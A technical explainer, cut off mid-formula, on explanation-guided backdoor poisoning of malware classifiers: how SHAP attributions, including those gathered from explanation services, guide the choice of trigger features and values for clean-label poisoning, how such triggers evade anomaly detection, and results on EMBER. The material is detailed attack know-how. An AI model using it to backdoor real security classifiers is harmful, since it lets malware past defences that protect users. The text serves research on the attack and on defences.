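# Backdoor attacks guided by model explanations, and local differential privacy as a defence

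## Explanation services, SHAP values and backdoor attacks

An explanation-guided backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker chooses what to plant there by studying explanations of the model's predictions. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) introduced the attack against programs that classify software as harmful or harmless. *XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022; published 2023) describes a defence that randomises the explanations under local differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about the private input behind it. The defence assumes that people outside the company that owns the model can query it and receive explanations along with its predictions.

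### Prediction services that return explanations

In machine-learning-as-a-service, a customer uploads or crowdsources data, trains a model on it with a cloud provider's tools, and runs the model on the provider's machines. Users send an input over the network and get a prediction back. They do not see the model's parameters or the algorithm that produced them, so the literature calls such a model a black box.

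In *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) distinguish what a user knows about the model from what the interface discloses. A service can hide every parameter and still return much more information than a prediction. If the model is linear and the service returns the gradient (how fast the output changes as each input changes), a single query reveals all the weights.

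Model owners have ordinary reasons to return explanations along with predictions. A bank, for example, may have to tell an applicant why a model turned down a loan. Amazon Web Services' *Model Explainability* lists auditing and regulation, trust in the model, support for human decisions, and debugging as reasons. An explanation is usually a list of attributions, one number per input feature, each showing how much that feature raised or lowered that particular prediction. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* uses the example of a model that predicts how long a bike hire will last in minutes. If the request asks for explanations, the model's prediction comes with a score for each feature, such as the weather, measured against a baseline like the median ride.

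Several large providers document a feature in 2026 that returns attributions with predictions, though two of the best-known products are being phased out. AWS added attributions to live prediction endpoints in October 2022 (*Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions*, 2022). When an application sends a request, the explainer calls the model for predictions, and the endpoint returns the prediction and attributions together (AWS, *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*). AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers keep the service (AWS, *Clarify availability change*). Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut down its interfaces a year later. Google still documents attributions in other products. Its *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* describes a database function that returns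 them with the prediction for each row, and *Feature attributions for classification and regression* covers them on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex.

The data company Snowflake lets customers register models with an "explain" function that returns Shapley values for any inputs the caller passes in, according to Snowflake's *Model Explainability*. IBM's *Configuring explainability* describes a choice between SHAP and LIME for explaining individual predictions. Microsoft puts its SHAP explanations in a dashboard for people who build and check models. An older Azure toolkit could place a "scoring explainer" next to a live model, according to Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)*. Support for that toolkit ended on 30 June 2026, although Microsoft's *Upgrade deployment endpoints to SDK v2* says existing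 workflows will keep operating.

On AWS, attributions go to the application that called the endpoint, and the application's owner decides what to pass on to users. Nguyen and colleagues assume broader access, with a cloud-hosted malware classifier that returns a full explanation to anyone who submits a file. An owner can still build such a service even though the managed products have been scaled back, since both AWS and Google direct customers to the free SHAP software library. But an attack that relies on these explanations can target only services whose owners have chosen to provide them.

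Each list of attributions describes only one prediction, so Google Cloud recommends adding up or averaging attributions over a whole dataset to learn how the model behaves in general. Nguyen and colleagues call the list for one input a sample-level explanation and the sum over many inputs an aggregated explanation. Developers use the aggregated explanation to find faults in the model, but an attacker can also compute it from saved query results alone and use it to choose the features for a backdoor.

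### The Shapley value

Most of these products compute Shapley values or approximations to them. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For a prediction, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ the output when the model knows only the features in the subset $S$. Feature $i$ then receives

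$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

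For example, suppose a malware classifier uses two features, A and B. It outputs 0 given neither feature, −1 given only A, +2 given only B, and −0.5 given both. We can add the features in two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −1 | +0.5 |
| B, then A | −2.5 | +2 |
| Average | −1.75 | +1.25 |

The attributions add up to −0.5, the output with both features known. Severi and colleagues use the logit scale, where 0 means even odds and positive outputs indicate malware. An output of −0.5 means the file has about a 38% probability of being malicious, so a classifier with a 50% threshold labels it benign. Feature B alone would have put the probability at 88%. Feature A is goodware-oriented, meaning that its negative attribution pushes the verdict towards "benign".

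A's contribution also depends on which other features are present. It lowers the output by 1 on its own and by 2.5 when B is present. The same feature can therefore get quite different attributions in different files, and even change sign, so a single explanation is a poor guide to the model as a whole, and a sum over thousands is a much better one.

### From Shapley values to SHAP

There are two obstacles to applying the formula directly to a real classifier. The first is that most models cannot accept an input with missing features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. In practice, SHAP implementations usually fill the gaps with values from a set of background samples. This treats the features as independent, which software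 features often are not, so the model may have to score combinations that no real file contains. The expected output with no features known is called the baseline, or base value, and was 0 in the example above.

Lundberg and Lee also give a reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of sharing out credit. They consider explanations that take the form of a sum, a baseline plus one term per feature, and ask for three properties:

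- Local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions together equal the model's actual output for that input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

Only one explanation of this form satisfies all three, and its terms are the Shapley values. But these values depend on the baseline, and Google Cloud warns that attributions can change significantly when the owner picks a different one.

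The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The malware classifiers in this literature use 2,351 features, and the number of subsets of those features has 708 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing SHAP values exactly is NP-hard in general. SHAP software therefore either uses the structure of a particular kind of model or approximates the values.

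TreeSHAP reads the branches of a decision-tree model and, according to Google Cloud, computes exact SHAP values. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP values for neural networks from their gradients. Both methods need access to the model itself, which the owner of a service has but an outsider does not.

KernelSHAP needs only the ability to send queries. To explain one input, it picks a subset of features, keeps their real values, fills in the rest from background data and asks the model for its output. After repeating this for many subsets it fits a linear regression to the results, with one coefficient per feature, giving each subset $S$ the weight

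$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features get the most weight. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the regression must reproduce the baseline and the actual output exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the two-feature case, the infinite weights require $\phi_A+\phi_B=-0.5$. Minimising $(-1-\phi_A)^2+(2-\phi_B)^2$ under that constraint gives $\phi_A=-1.75$ and $\phi_B=+1.25$, the same values as before.

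With thousands of features, KernelSHAP can sample only a small fraction of the feature subsets, so its attributions are estimates, and explaining each input takes many queries. KernelSHAP matters for security because an attacker can run it too, even against a service that returns only prediction scores, provided that the attacker has some background data and the service's owner allows that many queries.

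### Faithfulness

An explanation is useful to the extent that it reflects what the model does, and the literature calls this faithfulness. The attributions define a simple stand-in for the model, a linear function $g$ that starts at the baseline and adds the attribution of each feature present. One can then compare $g$ with the real model $f$ on inputs near the one under explanation. Nguyen and colleagues measure the gap for an input $x$ as

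$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z\in N(x)}\bigl(g(z)-f(z)\bigr)^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $N(x)$ is a set of neighbouring inputs that the explainer generates and the exponential makes close neighbours count for more than distant ones. A small loss means a faithful explanation.

Even exact Shapley values usually leave some loss. In the example, $g$ predicts −1.75 for A alone, where the model gives −1, and +1.25 for B alone, where the model gives +2. Each prediction is off by 0.75 because a sum of separate terms cannot express how A and B interact. The squared errors total about 1.1, ignoring the distance weights. If the two attributions are swapped, so that A gets +1.25 and B gets −1.75, they still add up to −0.5, and a user who checked only the total would not notice the change. However, the squared errors rise to about 19. Any defence that alters attributions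 to keep attackers from reading them also increases this loss, by an amount that depends heavily on which features it disturbs.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks on a classifier differ mainly in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious file until the trained model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model less accurate overall, while others aim to make it misclassify one particular file.

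A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning. The attacker plants a trigger, a particular combination of features and values, in part of the training data, and the model learns to associate it with a class of the attacker's choosing. The backdoored model should treat ordinary files just as a clean one would, but classify malware that carries the trigger as benign. Severi and colleagues point out that a backdoor takes more effort at the outset than evasion, but the same trigger can then get many different pieces of malware past the classifier, and possibly past the classifiers of several companies. To avoid notice, the attacker wants to poison few samples and alter few features in each.

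Research on backdoors began with image recognition, and the early work assumed a powerful attacker. In one standard scenario, the victim hands the whole training process to the attacker. In another, the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already corrupted and adapts it. Severi and colleagues doubt that either scenario fits a security company, which will generally train its own models or at least control the software that trains them. They argue that the company's weak point is its training data.

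A commercial malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is harder to collect than malware, since it includes programs that firms write for internal use, old versions of popular applications and the output of many different compilers. Companies therefore buy files from threat-intelligence platforms, to which anybody can submit samples. The platform runs a set of antivirus engines on each sample and records their verdicts. The company combines these files with a smaller collection that it has vetted itself, extracts features and trains its model. Few companies could afford the specialists and tools needed to screen all the incoming files carefully.

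Anyone can thus put files into the training data, but the antivirus engines set the labels. To get malware labelled benign, an attacker would have to fool the engines. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by adding the trigger to harmless programs, which remain harmless, and submitting those instead. The engines correctly label them benign, so a company that audits its training set for wrong labels will find none among them. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware and releases it, and a classifier that has learned to associate the trigger with harmless software classifies the malware as benign.

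This account of the pipeline is plausible. It is based on how the industry is known to gather data, and co-authors Jim Meyer and Scott Coull worked on it while at the security company FireEye. However, the experiments poison research datasets rather than a vendor's live feed, so they do not show how many poisoned files would survive a particular company's deduplication and filtering.

### EMBER and the two classifiers

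The main dataset in those experiments is EMBER, a public benchmark of Windows programs from the security company Endgame. Anderson and Roth (2018) built it from 1.1 million files in the portable executable format, which Windows uses for applications and shared libraries. The training set has 600,000 labelled files, half malicious and half benign, and 300,000 unlabelled files that the backdoor experiments ignore. The test set has another 200,000 files, split the same way between malicious and benign. Poisoning 1% of the labelled training data therefore means poisoning 6,000 files.

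EMBER's labels come from VirusTotal, which runs submitted files through many antivirus engines. Anderson and Roth counted a file as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. The labelled data therefore leave out files on which engines disagree, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy". High scores on it do not carry over to the doubtful files that a working product also has to classify.

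For legal reasons, EMBER contains only features of programs, not the programs themselves. Software extracted these features by static analysis, which means without running the programs. Some features describe the file directly, such as its size, its number of sections or the version of the linker that assembled it. Others are statistics of its bytes and readable text. The largest group, 1,280 of the 2,351 numbers describing each file, records which libraries and functions the program imports. Because the number of possible names is unlimited, EMBER uses a hash function to sort them into a fixed number of bins. Every file therefore yields a list of the same length, but different names can land in the same bin, and an attacker will find it hard to set a chosen bin to a chosen value by editing a program.

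Severi and colleagues trained two models on these features. LightGBM is a software library for gradient-boosted decision trees, a technique that builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The EMBER version, also called LightGBM for short, has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. EmberNN is a neural network that Severi and colleagues designed, with four densely connected layers, the last of which outputs the probability of malware. Their scores before any poisoning were close. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught; 1 is perfect.)

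| Model | Type | Explainer used in the attack | F1 score | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Decision trees | TreeSHAP | 0.9861 | 1.12% | 1.67% |
| EmberNN | Neural network | GradientSHAP | 0.9911 | 0.67% | 1.11% |

A product that blocked one in ninety harmless programs would soon lose customers, so vendors set a stricter threshold. When Anderson and Roth kept the false alarm rate below 0.1%, their LightGBM model still caught about 93% of the malware.

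EMBER has aged and has a successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), but researchers still use the older releases. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tests its attacks on a classifier trained on the 2018 edition. Severi and colleagues used the first edition, whose files date from 2017.

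## How explanations summed over many queries are turned into a trigger

An attacker backdooring a classifier trained on EMBER has 2,351 features to choose from and wants to alter only a few. Severi and colleagues use a feature selector to pick the trigger's features and a value selector to pick a value for each. Both selectors use SHAP values summed over many files. Why these sums should help depends on how poisoned files change a classifier's decision boundary, the border in feature space between files it labels malicious and files it labels benign.

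### How poisoned files move the boundary

Each file can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Adding the trigger to a set of harmless files gives them identical values in a few dimensions and leaves the others unchanged. These poisoned files form a dense cluster in the trigger's dimensions, and all of them are labelled "benign". Because their other features vary, the trigger is the only clue they all share, so training shifts the model's boundary to put the cluster on the benign side. Malware carrying the trigger then tends to fall on that side too.

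The attack is harder because ordinary files near the cluster also influence the boundary, and some of them are malware. The attacker also leaves most of the malware's features unchanged, and these are still evidence that the file is malicious. Suppose a clean model gives a piece of malware a logit of +4, which is a 98% probability of being malicious. The trigger has to lower the logit by more than 4 for a classifier with a 50% threshold to classify the file as benign.

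According to Severi and colleagues, the attacker can still win if the poisoned files are numerous enough, if few ordinary files surround them, or if the model has little confidence in that part of the boundary. The number of poisoned files determines how dense the cluster is. The choice of features and values determines where it sits, and Severi and colleagues propose two strategies for placing it:

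- Overwhelm weak evidence. The attacker looks for places near the boundary where the model has little to go on, so that the poisoned files easily outweigh what is there.
- Blend into goodware. The attacker looks for a region that harmless software already fills, and adds enough poisoned files to make its features count as strong evidence of harmlessness even in malware.

A trigger that blends in with ordinary goodware is harder to notice, but the model also tends to learn less from it. With the usual logistic loss, training on a file labelled "benign" lowers the model's output in proportion to the probability of malware that the model currently assigns to the file. A poisoned file rated 90% likely to be malware therefore has ninety times the effect of one rated 1%. If the trigger looks like goodware, the model already classifies most of the poisoned files as benign, so training on them changes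 it little.

The same reasoning applies to choosing which harmless files to poison. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that poisoning harmless files that resembled malware worked better than poisoning harmless files chosen at random. They attribute this to these files being closer to the boundary.

### Reading summed SHAP values as confidence

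To use either strategy, the attacker needs to know where the model is confident, preferably through a method that works for any type of model. Severi and colleagues argue that SHAP values provide this information. A file's attributions add up to the model's output minus the baseline, so each attribution can be read as the evidence one feature contributes to the classification. An attribution near zero means that the feature contributes almost no evidence.

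Summing a feature's attributions over many files shows which class, if either, it pushes the model towards overall. If the sum is large and negative, the feature usually pushes towards goodware, and the attacker can use it to blend in with goodware. If the sum is near zero, the feature does not consistently push towards either class, which Severi and colleagues take as a sign of weak confidence.

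However, a SHAP value is only a rough measure of confidence. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that it measures how far a feature moves the output from the baseline, whereas a gradient measures how quickly the output changes as the feature changes. A feature can have an attribution of zero in a file where a small change to it would alter the output sharply. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for sufficiently flexible models and without further assumptions, SHAP values cannot be relied on to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes near a given input.

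Summing SHAP values over more files does not always reveal that a model depends on a feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two features on data that lie in a ring. One feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring, yet the function clearly depends on that feature. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different samples and so evaluates the function off the ring, where its values can be chosen to cancel the feature's effect.

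These results describe possible failures, but an attacker does not need a guarantee against them. A trigger with eight or sixteen features can work even if the attacker has misjudged a few of them.

Signed sums have a further weakness that affects ordinary models too. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=w_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr).$$

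For each feature, these values sum to zero over the files used to compute the average $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$, however large the feature's weight. The same happens with any model if the explainer follows Lundberg and Lee's definition exactly. The expected output given any subset of the features, averaged over all the data, equals the baseline, so learning one more feature does not change the average.

Real explainers approximate the definition and often use a small background set, so their sums are not exactly zero. Still, a signed sum is most informative when the attacker's files differ from the background data, for example because most of the attacker's files are harmless. For a linear model, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average value in the attacker's files and its average value in the background data.

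### Selecting features

Severi and colleagues define two feature selectors. LargeSHAP adds up the attributions with their signs, and LargeAbsSHAP adds up their absolute values:

$$\text{LargeSHAP}(i)=\sum_{x\in X}\phi_i(x),\qquad \text{LargeAbsSHAP}(i)=\sum_{x\in X}\bigl|\phi_i(x)\bigr|.$$

An attacker looking for goodware-oriented features picks those with the most negative LargeSHAP scores. LargeAbsSHAP ignores direction and ranks features by their overall effect on the model's output. It is the closest equivalent to the "feature importance" that decision-tree software reports.

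The table compares the two on four files. Features A and B are unrelated to the earlier example. The model barely uses feature C.

| Feature | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | +1.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | 5.4 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 |

LargeSHAP picks A, which pushes the classification toward goodware in every file. LargeAbsSHAP picks B, which has a larger effect than A in each file, but toward goodware in some files and malware in others. B and C have almost the same signed sum, although B often has a strong effect on the classification and C rarely does. A signed sum near zero can therefore mean that a feature's effects cancel out or that it has almost no effect, and the absolute sum distinguishes these cases.

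Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that importance and direction can come apart completely. They consider the model

$$f(X_1,X_2)=a\,\bigl(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr)+c\,X_2,$$

where the features are independent with mean zero and $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. If $a$ is large enough compared with $c$, then $X_1$ has the larger average absolute SHAP value. But raising $X_1$ increases the output on one side of zero and decreases it on the other, so the best linear summary of the model gives $X_1$ a coefficient of zero. It gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $c$. Kim and colleagues measure direction with these coefficients and not with signed sums, which would average out to zero for both features.

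Researchers outside security use the same two kinds of sum. To discard data that a classifier did not need, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, 2026) averaged attributions with their signs, which plays down features that push predictions in both directions, and averaged absolute values to find the most active features. They kept only the features that did well on both measures, whereas Severi and colleagues use one or the other, depending on the attacker's strategy.

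### Selecting values

The attacker then has to choose a value for each feature. An arbitrary number might be impossible in a real program, so Severi and colleagues choose only from values that occur in their data. For a given feature, let $c_v$ be the number of files in which it has the value $v$. The three value selectors each take the value with the lowest score:

$$\text{MinPopulation:}\quad \arg\min_v\; c_v$$

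$$\text{CountSHAP:}\quad \arg\min_v\;\left[\frac{\alpha}{c_v}+\beta\sum_{x:\,x_i=v}\phi_i(x)\right]$$

$$\text{CountAbsSHAP:}\quad \arg\min_v\;\left[\frac{\alpha}{c_v}+\beta\sum_{x:\,x_i=v}\bigl|\phi_i(x)\bigr|\right]$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of a value's frequency relative to its attributions. Severi and colleagues found that setting both to 1 worked well for CountSHAP.

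MinPopulation picks the rarest value, so few ordinary files share it and counteract the poisoned ones. CountSHAP picks a common value that the model associates with goodware. This helps the trigger blend in, but many ordinary files also have that value and influence the decision boundary. CountAbsSHAP is meant as a compromise and selects values that are not too rare and that the model does not associate strongly with either class.

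Suppose a feature has three possible values, and $\alpha=\beta=1$.

| Value | Files with this value | Attribution in each file | CountSHAP score | CountAbsSHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 10 | +0.01 in half, −0.01 in half | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Popular | 5,000 | −0.4 | about −2,000 | about 2,000 |

MinPopulation chooses the rare value, CountSHAP the popular one and CountAbsSHAP the neutral one.

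The example also shows that the frequency term is weak. It can never exceed 1, while the sum of attributions can run into the thousands. This does little harm in CountSHAP, because a common goodware-oriented value also builds up a large negative sum. In CountAbsSHAP, every additional file increases the sum, so popular values score badly unless their attributions are tiny. If the average absolute attribution is $m$, the score is $1/c_v+m\,c_v$, which is lowest when $c_v=1/\sqrt{m}$. The best score therefore goes to a value found in about 10 files if the average is 0.01, and in about 100 files if it is 0.0001. Both are rare in a training set of 600,000 files, so with equal weights CountAbsSHAP is much closer to MinPopulation than its description as a compromise suggests.

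### Independent selection

To overwhelm weak evidence, Severi and colleagues use what they call independent selection, choosing the features first and then a value for each feature separately. LargeAbsSHAP picks the features, and either MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP picks the values.

A model can rely heavily on a feature and still have weak confidence about some of its values, so the two selectors do different jobs. The feature selector picks important features because the model already uses them to separate malware from goodware, which gives the attacker influence over its output. The value selector then picks a value of that feature that is rare in the training data or that the model does not firmly associate with either class.

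The weakness of this method is that it can combine values that are each possible but never occur together. Suppose three values each appear independently in 1% of 600,000 files. One file in a million would have all three, so the expected number in the dataset is 0.6. Severi and colleagues found that when features were selected independently, no ordinary files shared the trigger after just three or four features. Only the poisoned files then occupy that part of the feature space, which makes the trigger powerful but also easy to spot.

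### Greedy combined selection

For blending in, Severi and colleagues choose features and values together. Their combined strategy starts with a table of the attacker's files and a matching table of SHAP values, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Use LargeSHAP to find the most goodware-oriented feature that is not yet in the trigger.
2. Use CountSHAP to choose a common, goodware-oriented value for it.
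3. Add the feature and value to the trigger.
4. Remove every file that does not have this value, along with its SHAP values.
5. Repeat with the remaining files until the trigger is large enough.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never revises an earlier one, so it may miss a better combination. Its advantage is that at least one real file always contains the complete trigger, because step 4 takes each new value from a file that already has all the earlier ones.

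For example, if 1,000 harmless files differ in two features and every attribution is −0.1, CountSHAP chooses the most common value.

| Number of files | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | a | y |
| 300 | b | x |
| 300 | c | x |

The most common value of feature 1 is *a* and the most common value of feature 2 is *x*, but no file has both. If the combined strategy starts with feature 1, it chooses *a* and removes the 600 files without it. All the remaining files have *y*, so the trigger becomes *a* and *y*, which 400 real files share.

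On the Windows data, Severi and colleagues report that hundreds or thousands of ordinary files still shared the trigger when it had as many as 32 features. If each of 32 steps kept 80% of the files, about 475 of the original 600,000 would remain. The algorithm can keep such a large share at each step because features of real software are correlated, so programs that share one feature often share many others.

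A combination found in real goodware is also more likely to be possible in an actual program. Severi and colleagues say this holds only if the attacker can change every feature the algorithm considers and those features do not depend on any that it leaves out. Even then, the trigger may not suit every piece of malware. For instance, lowering some features would break the program, so a file that already exceeds the trigger's value for one of them cannot carry the trigger. Severi and colleagues suggest artificially raising the SHAP values of unsuitable choices so that they look malware-oriented and the algorithm avoids them.

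The naturalness of a trigger can be checked by adding it to harmless files and seeing whether a clean model still recognises them as harmless. Severi and colleagues found that a clean EmberNN model often misclassified almost all of these files, but with triggers from the combined strategy, its accuracy changed by only about 0.3% on average.

Utomo and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping the trigger's features fixed and changing only the method for choosing values. They poisoned 1% of the training data for a LightGBM classifier, then ran Isolation Forest, an algorithm that flags unusual data points, on the 32 top-ranked features. The table gives the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest found across two datasets and two ways of choosing which files to poison. Utomo and colleagues devised the LowSignedSHAP and CorrCountAbsSHAP selectors, and the others come from Severi and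 colleagues.

| Value selector | Attributions used | Considers whether values occur together | Poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | None | No | 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | Absolute | No | 99.7–100% |
| LowSignedSHAP | Signed | No | 98.5–99.0% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | Absolute | Yes | 1.1–10.3% |
| Combined | Signed | Yes | 0–2.6% |

The results suggest that requiring a trigger's values to occur together makes it hard to detect. LowSignedSHAP chooses values that point towards goodware, yet Isolation Forest found nearly all of its poisoned files. Like CountAbsSHAP, CorrCountAbsSHAP selects values that provide weak evidence, but it also considers which values occur together. Isolation Forest missed about 90% or more of its poisoned files. Triggers that were harder to find were usually weaker as attacks, as the argument about training errors predicts. Utomo and colleagues altered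 only lists of features and built no working programs, so their figures do not show how natural a complete file would look.

An attacker can also make a backdoor less conspicuous without relying on natural-looking values. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposes a selective backdoor, designed to protect only the attacker's own malware family, and reports that this selectivity makes the backdoor stealthier.

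### Carrying out the attack through an explanation service

In their basic scenario, Severi and colleagues give the attacker the model and its training data, so the attacker can compute all the SHAP values directly. Nguyen and colleagues make the attacker an ordinary user of their explanation service, which also collects training files from its users. (Attackers who receive no explanations have other options, such as training a surrogate model.)

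The attacker sends in a set of files $A$ and saves the explanation $w_x$ that comes back for each file $x$. Adding these up gives the aggregated explanation

$$w_A=\sum_{x\in A}w_x.$$

Summing the explanations over the attacker's queries gives the LargeSHAP score of every feature at once, computed on the attacker's files instead of the training set. The attacker greedily selects a combination of the most goodware-oriented features for the trigger and submits the poisoned files through the same service.

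The attacker may not need a huge number of explanations. Suppose attributions vary from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker wants to distinguish two features whose average attributions differ by 0.05. If the two vary independently, the standard error of the difference over $n$ files is $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$. About 800 files bring it down to 0.025, half the gap between the features. Halving the gap quadruples the number of files required. But the attacker does not need the exact order of the features, as long as the chosen ones are strongly goodware-oriented.

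The combined strategy needs no more queries than the simple sum, because each time the algorithm discards files, the attacker can add up the saved explanations of the files that remain. But this requires the individual explanations, since the total $w_A$ does not show what each file contributed. LargeAbsSHAP also requires them, because the attacker has to take absolute values before adding.

The service's explanations contain only attributions, so the attacker must work out the feature values of the submitted files separately. That requires knowing which features the classifier uses, an assumption that Severi and colleagues list as a limitation of their attack. The attacker's files must also be similar enough to the company's data that summing attributions over either set would pick out the same features. The explanations describe the current model, but the poisoned files affect only the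 next one, so the attack works best if the company retrains on mostly the same data and the new model relies on much the same features.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately assume a strong attacker, who can tamper with the training data almost at will as long as they use feature values that already occur in the dataset. The defence is meant to keep the attacker from learning which features are at the top of the signed ranking in $w_A$.

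## How well these triggers worked against malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues first tested their basic scenario, in which the attacker has full access to the model and its training data, and let the attacker alter any feature. For each combination of strategy, trigger size and number of poisoned files, they trained five backdoored models and averaged the results.

The main measure is the backdoored model's accuracy on malware that carries the trigger. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The test includes only malware that the clean model detected without the trigger, so the figure starts at 100%. The other measures are accuracy on ordinary files and the rate of false alarms, since a company would probably notice if either got worse.

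### LightGBM

The table gives LightGBM's accuracy on trigger-carrying malware when the trigger had 8 features.

| Strategy | 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%) | 3,000 (0.5%) | 6,000 (1%) | 12,000 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP values | 30.9% | 10.1% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| Independent, MinPopulation values | 32.0% | 20.6% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
| Combined | 49.5% | 37.3% | 23.7% | 17.8% |

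With 1% poisoning, the best trigger got 97% of the malware past the classifier. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%, and the false alarm rate never averaged more than 1.21%, compared with 1.12% before the attack. A company that tested this model on ordinary files would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Longer triggers strengthened the attack more than extra poisoned files did. With 16 features and only 1,500 poisoned files, accuracy on malware carrying the trigger fell to 2.5% with CountAbsSHAP values, 4.3% with MinPopulation values and 0.8% with the combined strategy. The combined strategy, which was the weakest with 8 features, was the strongest with 16. An attacker who can edit enough features can therefore use a natural-looking trigger with little loss of effectiveness.

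A commercial vendor that trains on 50 million files would have to take in 500,000 poisoned ones to reach a poisoning rate of 1%. The experiments used only one size of training set, so they do not show whether the attack depends on the share of files that are poisoned or on their number.

### EmberNN, and why more poison sometimes hurt the attack

The neural network was harder to attack. The table gives its accuracy on trigger-carrying malware.

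| Strategy | Trigger features | 3,000 poisoned files | 6,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP values | 16 | 21.0% | 36.8% | 53.8% |
| Independent, MinPopulation values | 16 | 18.9% | 33.5% | 50.6% |
| Combined | 16 | 11.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP values | 32 | 13.2% | 20.4% | 28.3% |
| Combined | 32 | 4.80% | 5.05% | 4.47% |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP values | 128 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
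| Combined | 128 | 0.74% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

The combined strategy did best at every size, but its results barely changed when the number of poisoned files quadrupled. This suggests that the trigger may work largely without the poisoning. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, rebuilt the 2021 triggers for a similar network and first tested them on an unpoisoned model. The combined trigger cut that model's accuracy on malware to 43.9% with 4 features, 25.8% with 8 and 19.3% with 16. The independent triggers had no effect until the model was poisoned.

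The combined trigger is partly an evasion attack, because it gives malware so many features of harmless software that even a network trained without poisoned files misclassifies most of it. Severi and colleagues' result tables for EmberNN start at 3,000 poisoned files, so they do not separate this effect from that of the poisoning. Based on Tian and colleagues' figures, the trigger alone could account for most of the combined strategy's success against the neural network at 16 features.

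Strangely, when the independent strategies used 16 features, quadrupling the poison more than doubled the share of malware that EmberNN caught. Severi and colleagues say only that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison for this model.

Tian and colleagues tested this effect directly. They scored each harmless file by how typical it was of goodware, then poisoned between 1 and 10,000 files with different average scores. Poisoning a larger number of typical files weakened the attack, while poisoning more unusual ones weakened it much less. Severi and colleagues had picked their files at random, so most were probably typical. Tian and colleagues argue that too many typical files keep the model from giving the trigger much weight, because it can already recognise such files as harmless from their other features.

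That accounts for typical files adding little, but it is less clear why they should make the attack worse. The scaling of features may be part of the reason, although neither paper tests this. Tian and colleagues' network standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose almost all files have similar values for a feature and a share $p$ of them has a trigger value far from the rest. After standardisation the trigger value is about

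$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

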